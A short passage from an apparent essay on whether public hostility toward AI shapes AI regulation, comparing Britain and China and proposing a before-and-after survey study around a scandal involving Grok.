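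Britain shows that a wary public does not guarantee strict AI rules, and China shows that strict rules can exist without a wary public. Neither case shows that public opinion has no effect, since we can't know whether Britain's rules would be even weaker if its public liked AI.

Following the same countries over time would be a better test, because wealth and political systems change slowly while opinion can shift in a month. Researchers could start with the Grok scandal by measuring how much news coverage it received in each country. They could then survey the same people about AI companies before and after the next such scandal, and record which governments tightened their rules afterwards. If the countries where anger rose most sharply acted first, and their new rules addressed the harm in the news, that would be much stronger evidence that hostility changes the law.
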